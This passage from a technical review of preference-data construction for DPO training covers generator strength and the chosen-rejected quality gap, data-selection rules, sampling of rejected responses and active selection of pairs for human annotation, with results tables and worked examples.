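They also looked at how the strength of the chosen generator affected results, using the best dataset for each generator. Even the 1.5B model's responses brought a gain. Stronger generators brought larger gains until they were as strong as the model being trained, after which extra strength hardly mattered. The method, if anything, favoured the large generators, because the 72B model's best result was picked from six possible partners and the 3B model's from only two.

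Pan and colleagues, starting from the same model, found that results kept improving as the chosen responses got better. Both studies found little benefit in widening a gap that was already clear, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. Their disagreement over the chosen response may come partly from the data. UltraFeedback's answers come largely from models older than Tülu 3, so Pan and colleagues' weaker tiers may fall below the level of the model in training. Geng and colleagues also found that improving the chosen response helps in that range. The benchmarks differ as well. Pan and colleagues' largest effect was on AlpacaEval 2, which makes up only one eleventh of the average here.

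Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than it was before training. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model, while the rejected responses came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues conjecture that this fall is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model writes, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

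The conjecture fits the formula for DPO's ideal model, in which good answers among the rejected responses cause the harm. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the 32B-over-14B dataset also paired two strong models and did not push the model below its starting point. Weaker pairs can fail too. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, training on a 7B-over-3B pair slightly lowered the score of an 8B model. Geng and colleagues leave open what makes a gap useful besides its size.

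### What the gap consists of

A model can score higher than another on average and still be worse at something important. Geng and colleagues tested whether their trained models resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The SFT model scored 90.1. Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered that to 74.7, while training on the Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. The 3B-over-1.5B pairs probably caused the larger drop because their chosen responses came from Qwen 3B, which is itself easier to jailbreak (57.6) than Qwen 1.5B (71.1).

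That explanation does not cover the Llama pairs. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, yet training a model to prefer the 3B answers still lowered that model's score to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the prompts, which all of these datasets share and which may expose few useful differences in safety. They did not test this by changing the prompts.

Reasoning tasks raise a similar problem, because the final answer is only part of what makes a solution good. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model Nemotron-8B on mathematics. Pairs from two small reasoning models, with the chosen solution from s1-7B and the rejected one from s1-3B, worked about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 in which a checker had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong.

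They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and generated the chosen responses with increasingly strong models, up to 49 billion parameters. Scores in mathematics barely changed, but scores on science and coding tasks, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. A builder who tests only on the subject of the training data could therefore miss these gains. The experiment cannot show that the wider gap caused them, because the rejected generator was fixed and every step that widened the gap also improved the chosen responses.

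*Decomposing the Delta* also compared all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1 on mathematics before training and between 71.9 and 73.0 afterwards. Training it to prefer right answers over wrong ones worked best, but even the reverse brought a gain. In the experiment with bold headings, by contrast, reversing the labels had reversed the effect. Final answers may capture too little of the quality of the reasoning, as Lee, Zhou and colleagues believe. Or DPO on any such pairs may help a little. A run with randomly assigned labels would help to tell these explanations apart.

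### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues analyse logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model, to explain how a model could learn from two others that are worse than itself. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls. An arrow at right angles to this boundary represents the correct labelling rule, and each model has its own arrow. A model's error rate is the angle between its arrow and the correct one, divided by 180 degrees. A model with 80% accuracy is therefore off by 36 degrees, one with 70% by 54 degrees, and one with 60% by 72 degrees.

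Suppose the student has 80% accuracy and its two teachers have 70% and 60%. For each input, the better teacher's label is the chosen response and the weaker teacher's label is the rejected one. The argument then runs as follows:

1. When the teachers agree, the chosen and rejected labels are identical and the student does not change.
2. When they disagree, training moves the student towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over all inputs, the student's arrow moves in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's, with both arrows scaled to length 1.
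3. Each teacher's arrow has a part that points along the truth and a part that points sideways, which is its error. The parts along the truth have lengths 0.59 and 0.31, the cosines of the two angles. Subtracting leaves 0.28, which still points the right way.
4. Subtraction also cancels any sideways error that the teachers share. The rest remains, but at first it harms the student only to the extent that it lines up with the student's own error. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so this rarely happens.

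Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher, and e₀, e_c and e_r for their sideways errors. The student starts to improve if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ ⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The terms in angle brackets on the right measure how closely the teachers' remaining errors line up with the student's. The theorem also requires enough dimensions, large batches, a small learning rate and a suitable stopping time. In this example, if the teachers' errors point in random directions, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help the student.

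The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it can be tiny. If all three sideways errors are at right angles to one another, the student can reach 80.2% accuracy at best. If training continues, the student eventually follows the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy falls towards 57%. If the teachers err in the same direction, most of their error cancels. The student can then reach about 87%, and it stays near 85% even after very long training. Related models plausibly make similar mistakes, which suggests a reason to take both responses from the same model family, as the recipe does.

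The proof helps explain the mechanism but shows little beyond that, because its loss has no reference model and omits the weight that makes pairs count for less once the model has learned them.

### Contrast in the Olmo 3 data

The Olmo 3 team discovered the need for a gap while trying to improve its chosen responses. For the Instruct model, which answers without a long reasoning trace, the team first updated the pipeline behind its OLMo 2 preference data by adding newer generators and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The average score was no better than with the old data. The team suspected that nearly all of the new generators were so good that the chosen and rejected responses no longer differed much.

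They then made the rejected responses worse on purpose. First they included answers from weaker models in every set of candidates, and then they always rejected the lowest-scoring candidate. Separately, they built pairs by the size rule, with Qwen3 32B's response chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's rejected. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks and the individual scores for four of them. BigBenchHard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

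| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | BigBenchHard | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 |
| Newer generators and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| + answers from weak models | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 |
| + lowest score rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
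| Size-based pairs only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Size-based and judged pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

Adding contrast raised the average by 2.0 points, while better models alone had added nothing. But on AlpacaEval 2, the newer generators and judge added 12.3 points over the old data, and the extra contrast added none. Pan and colleagues' results also relied on that benchmark, so which side of the pair seems to matter more may depend on what the builder measures.

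The size-based pairs did best on MATH but lowered IFEval below the SFT model's score, and the judged pairs recovered almost all of that loss. The two kinds of pair complement each other, and combining them gave the highest average, 2.8 points above size-based pairs alone. But more than two thirds of that gain comes from BigBenchHard. On the other eight benchmarks, the combination adds about one point on average.

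None of this tests the claim that weak chosen responses are enough, because Qwen3 32B is far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model in these experiments. The Olmo 3 results show that good chosen responses need a clear contrast, a more modest claim that Pan and colleagues accept.

Larger models tend to write longer answers, so size-based pairs also teach the model to be wordy, which was one of two side effects the team had to control. In a fifth of these pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens.

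The other side effect was overtraining. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic-puzzle benchmark stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 size-based pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune. This fits the logistic regression result, in which a student that follows the gap for too long loses its earlier gains.

### What survives reinforcement learning

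Reinforcement learning often follows DPO. The Olmo 3 team tested whether the benefit of preference pairs lasts through that later training, using the 7-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its preference pairs came from the same two Qwen3 models, this time reasoning at length. The SFT model averaged 70.1 on ten benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone raised that to 71.9 and DPO alone to 72.7, while DPO followed by reinforcement learning reached 74.1.

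Doing DPO first gave an advantage of 2.2 points, a third of it from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On IFEval and a logic benchmark, skipping DPO gave scores that were higher by half a point or less. These are single runs of 1,000 steps, so the small differences mean little. The DPO model also solved more competition problems than the SFT model when each had up to 32 attempts, which suggests that DPO did more than make the model more likely to give answers it could already find.

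The DPO checkpoint with the best scores was not always the best one to continue training from. For the Instruct model, controlling length during DPO lowered scores at first, especially in mathematics, but produced a better model after reinforcement learning. The team attributes this to the 8,000-token limit on answers during reinforcement learning, since a concise model can do more within that limit.

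### Checking the gap before training

A builder can measure the gap on a sample of 500 prompts before generating a full dataset. At the Tülu 3 rate of just under 4 cents a prompt, having a judge model score the responses costs less than $20. If the difference in grade within each pair has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average gap will have a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to tell a gap of 0.3 from one of 0.55. The plateau at 0.55 is only a rough target, because it comes from one model family, one starting model and one judge.

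If the gap is too small, switching to a weaker model for the rejected responses is usually the cheapest remedy, because small models cost little to run. If the gap is already wide, the evidence gives little reason to widen it further. Grading safety, instruction following and length separately on the same sample makes more sense, since the size rule can rank the responses wrongly on any of them.

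Size-based labels also make human labour more useful for checking a sample of pairs than for labelling them all. At 25 cents per comparison, having people label all 264,806 pairs in the small-model recipe would cost about $66,000, and the labels they replaced would be free ones that are good enough to match the Tülu 3 data on average. Checking 200 pairs by hand would cost $50 and could show whether the larger model's answers are better in the ways the builder cares about.

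## The case for keeping only some of the pairs

Discarding some of the labelled pairs can improve a preference dataset. Several studies report that DPO on a selected part of a dataset, sometimes as little as a tenth, matches or beats DPO on all of it. The studies differ on which part to keep, with some selection rules keeping the pairs that are hardest for a model and others discarding them.

### What a dataset can do without

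Many preference pairs are redundant. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on a random tenth of each of four preference datasets. Compared with training on the full dataset, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was at most 1.3 points lower for three of the datasets and 1.5 points higher for the fourth. The SFT model scored only 2.6 in their set-up before preference training, so a random tenth gave nearly all of the benefit.

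The weight in the DPO gradient helps explain this. If the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, the pair has a weight of 0.05 and hardly affects the model any more. Dropping such pairs saves computing time but has little direct effect on the trained model.

Mislabelled pairs do more damage. As the model learns from correct pairs, it starts to assign a higher implicit reward to the response that a mislabelled pair rejects. When that gap reaches 2.5, the pair's weight is 0.92, about twenty times that of the learned pair. DPO therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that contradict the rest of the dataset, whether the model or the label is wrong.

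Finally, a correctly labelled pair can still be too difficult, as Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. A model that cannot identify why one proof is better than another can still lower its loss, for example by memorising the pair or relying on a spurious feature.

### Two ways to score a pair

Selection rules mostly use two measurements. The external margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, according to a separate reward model or judge model, and it estimates the quality gap. The implicit gap is the same difference computed from a language model's implicit rewards, and it measures how well that model has learned the pair. If either value is negative, the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one, contrary to the label.

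Every implicit gap is zero before training, so a builder has to train the model for a while first or use another model that has already been through DPO. Either way, each pair needs four forward passes, because the trained model and its reference model each process both responses.

### Keeping pairs with a large external margin

The simplest rule ranks pairs by external margin and keeps the top part. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with several alternatives on 48,908 training pairs from UltraFeedback. They measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's. The table gives their results on AlpacaEval prompts. Its last four rows cover their own rule, which is explained below.

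| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Largest GPT-4 margins, 64% | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| Largest reward-model margins, 64% | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| External and implicit margins combined | 80.9 | 71.1 |
| Middle implicit gaps, 80% | 77.3 | 63.9 |
| Middle loss differences, 80% | 84.4 | 68.1 |
| Middle of both, 64% | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Pairs outside the middle of both | 61.2 | 58.3 |

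Selecting pairs by the reward model's margin gained more than 5 points on both models, while selecting by GPT-4's margin gained 2.7 points on one and nothing on the other. The reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters, so a useful filter need not take much compute.

A reward model and the language model's implicit gap can both be wrong about a pair, so *Less Is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines them. The combined rule in the table is a different one, alignment potential (Huang and colleagues, 2025). It did better than the reward model alone on Qwen3 but worse on Llama, so adding the implicit gap did not reliably help.

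The LLM-jp-4 team used external scores as thresholds and did not rank the pairs. A pair stays only if it meets three conditions:

1. The best of the four answers reaches a minimum score from the judge model.
2. The best and worst answers differ by a minimum number of points.
3. The longer answer is at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one.

In the algebra problem whose answers scored 9, 7, 7 and 4, the 9 and the 4 make a clear pair. But if the 9 is 900 tokens long and the 4 is 500, their length ratio is 1.8 and the length rule removes the pair. This loses some good pairs, but it is meant to stop the model from learning that longer answers are better. No measured gain supports the thresholds, but a team building a real model thought they were worth enforcing.

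### Keeping the pairs a model finds hard

Qi and colleagues ignore the external margin and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gaps. They compute the gaps using an existing Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO, with its SFT version as the reference model, and then train another model on the selected pairs. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for Tülu 3 8B SFT. Its last column shows the scores for Gao and colleagues' rule, which Qi and colleagues describe as favouring large implicit gaps and low uncertainty in the reward model.

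| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | Gao and colleagues' rule, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |

The pairs with the smallest gaps beat a random tenth of the dataset by about 1.1 points on average. This is a fairer test of the selection rule than the comparison with all pairs, because on Skywork even a random tenth beat the full dataset.

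The result is weaker for reward models. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, the full dataset did better overall in three of four cases. With Skywork, the selected tenth raised accuracy on difficult chat questions from 68.9% to 77.9% but lowered it on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. A random tenth scored 63.4% on reasoning, so most of that loss came from using so little data.

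Qi and colleagues justify the rule with the DPO gradient, which gives more weight to pairs with smaller gaps. They consider only gaps of zero or more, because a negative gap suggests that the preference label is reversed. But their procedure sorts pairs by the signed gap, so it selects the pairs with negative gaps first, even though the justification excludes them. If the borrowed model disagrees with 20% of the labels, the selected tenth consists entirely of pairs on which it disagrees.

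Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, also favour pairs that the model gets wrong, but in mathematics, where a checker can compare final answers. Write m for the implicit gap and p = σ(m) for the model's confidence that the label is right. The utility of a pair is the squared gradient divided by the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes:

utility = (1 − p)² / (p(1 − p) + ε)

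The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Without it, the formula simplifies to (1 − p) / p, which equals exp(−m). A gap of 3 gives 0.05, a gap of 0 gives 1 and a gap of −2.5 gives 12. In this form, utility always rises as the gap falls, so it ranks pairs in the same order as Qi and colleagues' signed gap. Wu and colleagues present the curvature term as a guard against unstable pairs near m = 0, but removing it would not change this ranking.

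The curvature affects how pairs rank under the score they actually use, which applies the formula to each response separately, adds the results and divides by the length of the pair. Suppose one pair has implicit rewards of −2 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, and another has −1 and 1, so both gaps are −2. Before the division by length, the first pair scores 8.4 and the second 5.4. With the squared gradients alone, they would score 1.03 and 1.07, so the second pair would rank higher. Dividing by the curvature therefore favours pairs in which the model is badly wrong about one response.

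The full procedure has four steps:

1. A judge model sorts the 4,134 pairs into easy, medium and hard.
2. The team divides training into intervals, each with its own pool of pairs. Early pools contain more easy pairs and later ones more hard pairs.
3. At each interval, the current model scores every pair in the pool.
4. Training uses only the highest-scoring pairs. Keeping between 40% and 60% worked best.

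Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct averaged 37.5 over eight mathematics benchmarks when trained on the selected pairs, against 36.0 with all pairs and 35.4 with a random subset of the same size. The gains over all pairs were 1.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 2.4 at 7 billion. Repeating the 1.5B experiment with five seeds gave 37.3 against 36.1, so the gain is small but probably real. Wu and colleagues trained with noise-contrastive alignment, a method related to DPO that treats each response as a separate yes-or-no question, and they did not repeat the tests with DPO.

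### Discarding both extremes

Gao and colleagues would drop the hardest pairs. Zhang and colleagues drop the easiest as well. They first used an influence function to estimate how training on each pair affects performance on other pairs. The function is the dot product of the gradient from one training pair and the average gradient from a separate validation set. A high value means that learning the pair should also reduce the validation loss.

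Zhang and colleagues split 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The low-influence third made the models worse, to the point that they preferred the rejected responses in a held-out test set. The high-influence third first reduced the loss on that test set, but the loss later rose, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third improved the models steadily. The researchers suggest that validation labels are imperfect, so a pair that matches them extremely well is suspect too.

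Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. They therefore replaced it with two cheaper scores, which took five minutes:

1. Train the model on the dataset for one epoch.
2. Train a second copy on the validation pairs.
3. Compute each pair's loss difference, which is its DPO loss under the first model minus its loss under the second.
4. Compute each pair's implicit gap under the first model.
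5. Keep the pairs in the middle range on both scores, and train again on those.

Trimming a tenth from each end of both rankings leaves about 64% of the pairs. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average win rate over four sets of prompts from 77.8 to 86.6. (Zhang and colleagues report the gain as 11.42% because they divide by the original win rate.)

The table above shows that the gain comes from trimming by loss difference, which on its own added 4.3 points on Qwen3 and 6.0 on Llama. Trimming by implicit gap alone did nothing for Qwen3 and slightly hurt Llama, though it did help three smaller Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The implicit gap is also an unreliable proxy for influence. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, their correlation fell from as high as 0.67 early in training to 0.06 by the fifth epoch.

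Zhang and colleagues tuned their cut-offs separately for each model and made the rival rules keep the same fraction of pairs, which favours their own rule. The validation labels may also matter less than the theory suggests. When they flipped 40% of those labels, the Llama win rate on AlpacaEval was still 80.4, compared with 78.4 for training on all pairs. The discarded pairs also had some value, since a model trained only on them still beat the SFT model more than half the time on these prompts.

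### Six pairs under seven rules

The next table contains six invented pairs. The chosen score and external margin come from a judge model that uses a 10-point scale, and the implicit gap comes from the model being trained.

| Pair | Chosen score | External margin | Implicit gap | Likely description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 3.0 | Clear, and already learned |
| B | 9 | 5 | −1.0 | Clear, but the model gets it wrong |
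| C | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | A close call between good answers |
| D | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | A mediocre answer over a bad one |
| E | 4 | −3 | −2.5 | Mislabelled |
| F | 7 | 2 | 2.0 | Fairly clear, and mostly learned |

To make the rules comparable, we let each ranking keep half the pairs. For the combined rule, we add the two margins. For Zhang and colleagues' rule, we use only the implicit gap and drop one pair from each end. For Wu and colleagues' rule, we use the simple form of utility and assume that a checker has already removed E. For LLM-jp-4, we assume a minimum score of 7, a minimum difference of 2 and that all the lengths are acceptable.

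| Rule | Pairs kept | Average chosen score |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | A, B, C, D, E, F | 7.0 |
| Large external margin | A, B, D | 7.7 |
| Large combined margin | A, B, F | 8.3 |
| LLM-jp-4 thresholds | A, B, F | 8.3 |
| Small implicit gap (Qi and colleagues) | B, C, E | 7.0 |
| Large implicit gap (Gao and colleagues) | A, D, F | 7.0 |
| Middle implicit gap (Zhang and colleagues) | B, C, D, F | 7.3 |
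| High utility, labels checked (Wu and colleagues) | B, C, D | 7.3 |

The small-gap and large-gap rules keep no pairs in common. The small-gap rule keeps the mislabelled pair, E, and the large-gap rule discards B, which is probably the most useful pair in the set. The implicit gap is negative for both B and E, but the external margin separates them because the judge agrees with the label on B and disagrees with it on E.

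### What "hard" means

The studies use similar words for different kinds of difficulty. For Qi and colleagues, a pair is hard if another model, after its own preference training, still ranks it wrongly or only barely correctly. For Wu and colleagues, a pair is hard if the current model gets it wrong at this stage of training. Gao and colleagues focus on pairs that are too hard for a model to learn at all. A small external margin instead means that the two responses are about equally good, and people may find such a pair hard to rank too.

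It is also unclear how much a pair's difficulty depends on the model. Qi and colleagues computed gaps with three different pairs of models, and the resulting reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench. They conclude that mostly the same pairs are hard for different models, but different selections could also produce similar scores. Zhang and colleagues compared the selections directly and found that they varied from model to model, with more overlap within a model family. Wu and colleagues found changes even within one model, where the correlation between rankings early and late in training fell below 0.5. A selection made before training may therefore be out of date by the end.

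On UltraFeedback, the two selection methods conflict directly, but their results are compatible. Qi and colleagues keep only the tenth of pairs with the lowest implicit gaps, whereas Zhang and colleagues, when they trim by implicit gap, discard the lowest and highest tenths. Training on the lowest tenth alone gave the same AlpacaEval 2 score as training on everything, and removing it along with the highest tenth barely changed the results for either 8-billion-parameter model. The two studies computed the gaps with different models, so their lowest tenths will differ somewhat. Still, these pairs seem neither essential nor especially harmful. Most are probably labeled correctly, because a model trained on mostly reversed labels should not have improved so much.

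The fraction of pairs kept also matters. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Gao and colleagues' rule beat random selection for training reward models, but DPO on the pairs it selected did no better than DPO on random pairs on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The rule kept only the easiest tenth of the pairs in those tests, which is much more drastic than dropping the pairs that are too hard and leaves mainly pairs from which DPO has little left to learn.

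The case for keeping hard pairs is therefore strongest when something outside the model confirms the label. In Wu and colleagues' data, the chosen solution has the correct final answer and the rejected one does not, so a model that confidently prefers the rejected solution is wrong. In ordinary chat data, a large negative gap could also come from an annotator's mistake. A builder could keep such a pair if an external scorer agrees with the label, and otherwise send it for checking.

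### Choosing among many responses to one prompt

A builder who samples many responses to each prompt also has to select which two to pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 45.2 with 5 samples, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. More samples raised the AlpacaEval score at first and then lowered it, even though the chosen responses kept scoring higher.

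To find the cause, the researchers drew 200 responses to each prompt and computed the mean µ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They then always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one.

| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Near µ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
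| Near µ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Near µ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Near µ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Near µ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

A response near µ − 2σ was the best choice for all four models, but its advantage over other choices varied. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, anything between µ − 2σ and µ worked about as well. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the lowest response was nearly as good, but an average one lowered performance by more than 5 points.

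For one prompt in the study, a Skywork reward model scored 400 responses, with a mean of 11.6 and a standard deviation of 3.7. The target for the rejected response is therefore 11.6 − 2 × 3.7 = 4.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, about nine responses fall below 4.2, the lowest score is around 0.6, and the highest is about 22.5. The rule skips roughly the nine worst responses and pairs the one closest to 4.2 with the best.

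The study attributes the harm from using the lowest-scoring response to overfitting. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. DPO soon learns to separate such a pair and gains little from it afterwards. The worst of several hundred responses may also be flawed in an unusual way, so training on it would teach the model to avoid a mistake it rarely makes.

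A version of the rule that takes less compute uses the lowest-scoring of five samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen one. In the study, the lowest of five stands in for µ − 2σ, although on a bell curve it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rule still works, presumably because the exact position matters little in that range. More samples generally helped, although the gains shrank and Llama 3 8B Instruct did slightly worse with 200 samples than with 100.

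Taking many more samples helps only modestly. With 400 samples and a rejected response near µ − 2σ, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 49.1. That is 3.9 points above the study's own result with 5 samples, but only 0.9 above the 48.2 that Meng and colleagues published for DPO with 5 samples.

### Selection can change the chosen responses

Pan and colleagues found that improving the quality of the chosen responses helps the trained model more than widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses. A selection rule could therefore work because it happens to keep pairs whose chosen responses are better, even if its stated rationale is different.

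This explanation could apply especially to selection by external margin. The margin is the chosen score minus the rejected score, so ranking by margin partly ranks by chosen score. If both scores vary equally from prompt to prompt and follow bell curves, pairs whose margin is one point above the mean have chosen responses that score, on average, half a point above their mean and rejected responses that score half a point below theirs. This holds however strongly the two scores are correlated. If the chosen scores vary less, because most are near the top of the scale, they account for less than half of the extra margin. In the six-pair example, selecting by external margin raised the average chosen score from 7.0 to 7.7, and the LLM-jp-4 thresholds are designed to raise that average.

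Zhang and colleagues do not give the average quality of the chosen responses that each rule kept, so their table cannot separate the two explanations. Their comparison with RS-DPO, Khaki and colleagues' method of sampling new responses, suggests that response quality matters. On AlpacaEval prompts, RS-DPO scored 74.1 with Qwen3 8B, against 71.5 for the best selection rule, although it did worse with Llama.

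Qi and colleagues report the length of the pairs they kept but not the quality of the chosen responses. The bias may well be in the opposite direction here, toward worse-than-average responses, because a small implicit gap tends to go with a chosen response that the borrowed model scores lower than usual. Length could explain part of the gain, since the chosen responses in the kept pairs were about 7% longer. On RewardBench, keeping the longest tenth of Skywork beat a random tenth by 1.1 points, while the small-gap rule beat the random tenth by 4.0.

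The chosen solutions in Wu and colleagues' data can vary less in quality, because all of them are meant to be correct. But the selection score favours short pairs, so the selected solutions may be more concise.

Only *Finding the Sweet Spot* controls the chosen response directly. It also allows the reverse test, which keeps the gap at two standard deviations while both responses improve. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing µ with µ − 2σ gave 38.8, pairing µ + σ with µ − σ gave 43.7, and pairing µ + 2σ with µ gave 47.8. The two base models also improved at each step, while Mistral 7B Instruct rose from 24.8 to 29.6 and then fell to 26.8. This mostly supports Pan and colleagues. But the best chosen response helped little without a gap. When it was paired with a rejected response near µ + 2σ, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 25.9, barely above its 23.8 before training.

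A simple control would show whether the other rules help because they select pairs with better chosen responses. The builder scores all the chosen responses, draws a random subset with the same distribution of chosen scores as the selected subset, and trains a model on each. If the two models perform equally well, the quality of the chosen responses explains the gain. UltraFeedback already includes GPT-4 scores, so the control requires one extra training run.

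### What selection saves

Selecting from pairs that are already labelled saves training time but doesn't reduce the cost of annotation. Qi and colleagues took 83 minutes to compute the gaps, select a tenth of Skywork and train on it, compared with 126 minutes to train on all of it. If people had labelled 50,000 pairs at 25 cents each, the labels would have cost $12,500 even if the builder kept only a tenth of the pairs, or $2.50 for each pair kept.

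To save on labels, a builder has to choose the pairs before people label them. The signed rules cannot be used at that stage because they depend on knowing which response was chosen. The size of the difference between two reward-model scores and the size of the implicit gap can both be computed without labels.

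## The case for sending human annotators only selected items

A builder who cannot afford human labels for every pair can have a model label most of them and send human annotators only the pairs it is most likely to get wrong. A human label adds little when a model could have predicted it, so 10,000 labels on well-chosen pairs should be more useful than 10,000 on random ones. Selecting pairs for human annotation in this way is called active learning.

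### Finding the closest pairs

Most selection rules start from the size of a predicted margin, the difference between the rewards that a model assigns to two responses. The usual procedure runs in rounds:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The builder computes each response's implicit reward, or takes its score from a separate reward model.
3. For every pair, the builder subtracts one reward from the other and ignores the sign.
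4. People label the pairs with the smallest margins until the round's budget runs out.
5. A model labels the remaining pairs, or the builder leaves them out.
6. The builder trains the model on the new labels and recomputes the margins for the next round.

The logistic function turns a margin into a confidence. The table shows four invented pairs and how many bits of information a label would add for each. The answer to a two-way question can provide at most one bit.

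| Predicted margin | Model's confidence | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 0.94 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.53 |
| 3.5 | 97% | 0.19 |

A label for the first pair carries about five times as much information as a label for the last, but only if the model's confidence is accurate. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, the margin is large and the rule never sends that pair to a person. A margin can also be small because the two responses are about equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one response's true reward is 0.2 higher, people will prefer it only 55% of the time, so a single label is close to a coin toss.

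### Tests with simulated annotators

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested the rule with DPO. They trained Llama 3 8B with an initial round of SFT and DPO, then had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, which makes 28 possible pairs per prompt. In one set of runs, they chose one of the 28 pairs for each prompt by margin. In another, they took a random pair for each prompt and used its margin to decide which prompts to keep. In both, selecting the smallest margins gave better results than random selection, and selecting the largest gave worse results. When they added pairs in order of increasing margin, the last 5,000 lowered performance.

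They also compared ways of spreading a fixed budget over several rounds. Spending most of it in the early rounds worked best, and saving it for the later ones worked worst. A likely reason is that early labels improve the model that writes all the later responses.

The "annotator" in these experiments was a reward model, PairRM. It labels pairs consistently, however close the two responses are, and Yang and colleagues treat its labels as correct. The experiments therefore don't test the main risk of sending close pairs to people, which is that human labels become unreliable.

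The predicted margins were also a poor guide to how close the pairs were. The trained model agreed with PairRM on about 55% of the small-margin pairs and on only 61 to 63% of the large-margin ones, where it was most confident. Many of the selected pairs may therefore have had a clear winner that the model had not yet learned to recognise.

In a more recent test, *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection over random pairs. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses during training, and used judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. Active selection made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

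However, Oh and colleagues used a nearly opposite rule, picking the prompts on which the model's output was most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. Yang and colleagues had already found that selecting pairs with large margins worked worse than random selection, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Oh and colleagues showed that one published form of active selection does not help, but they did not test the smallest-margin rule.

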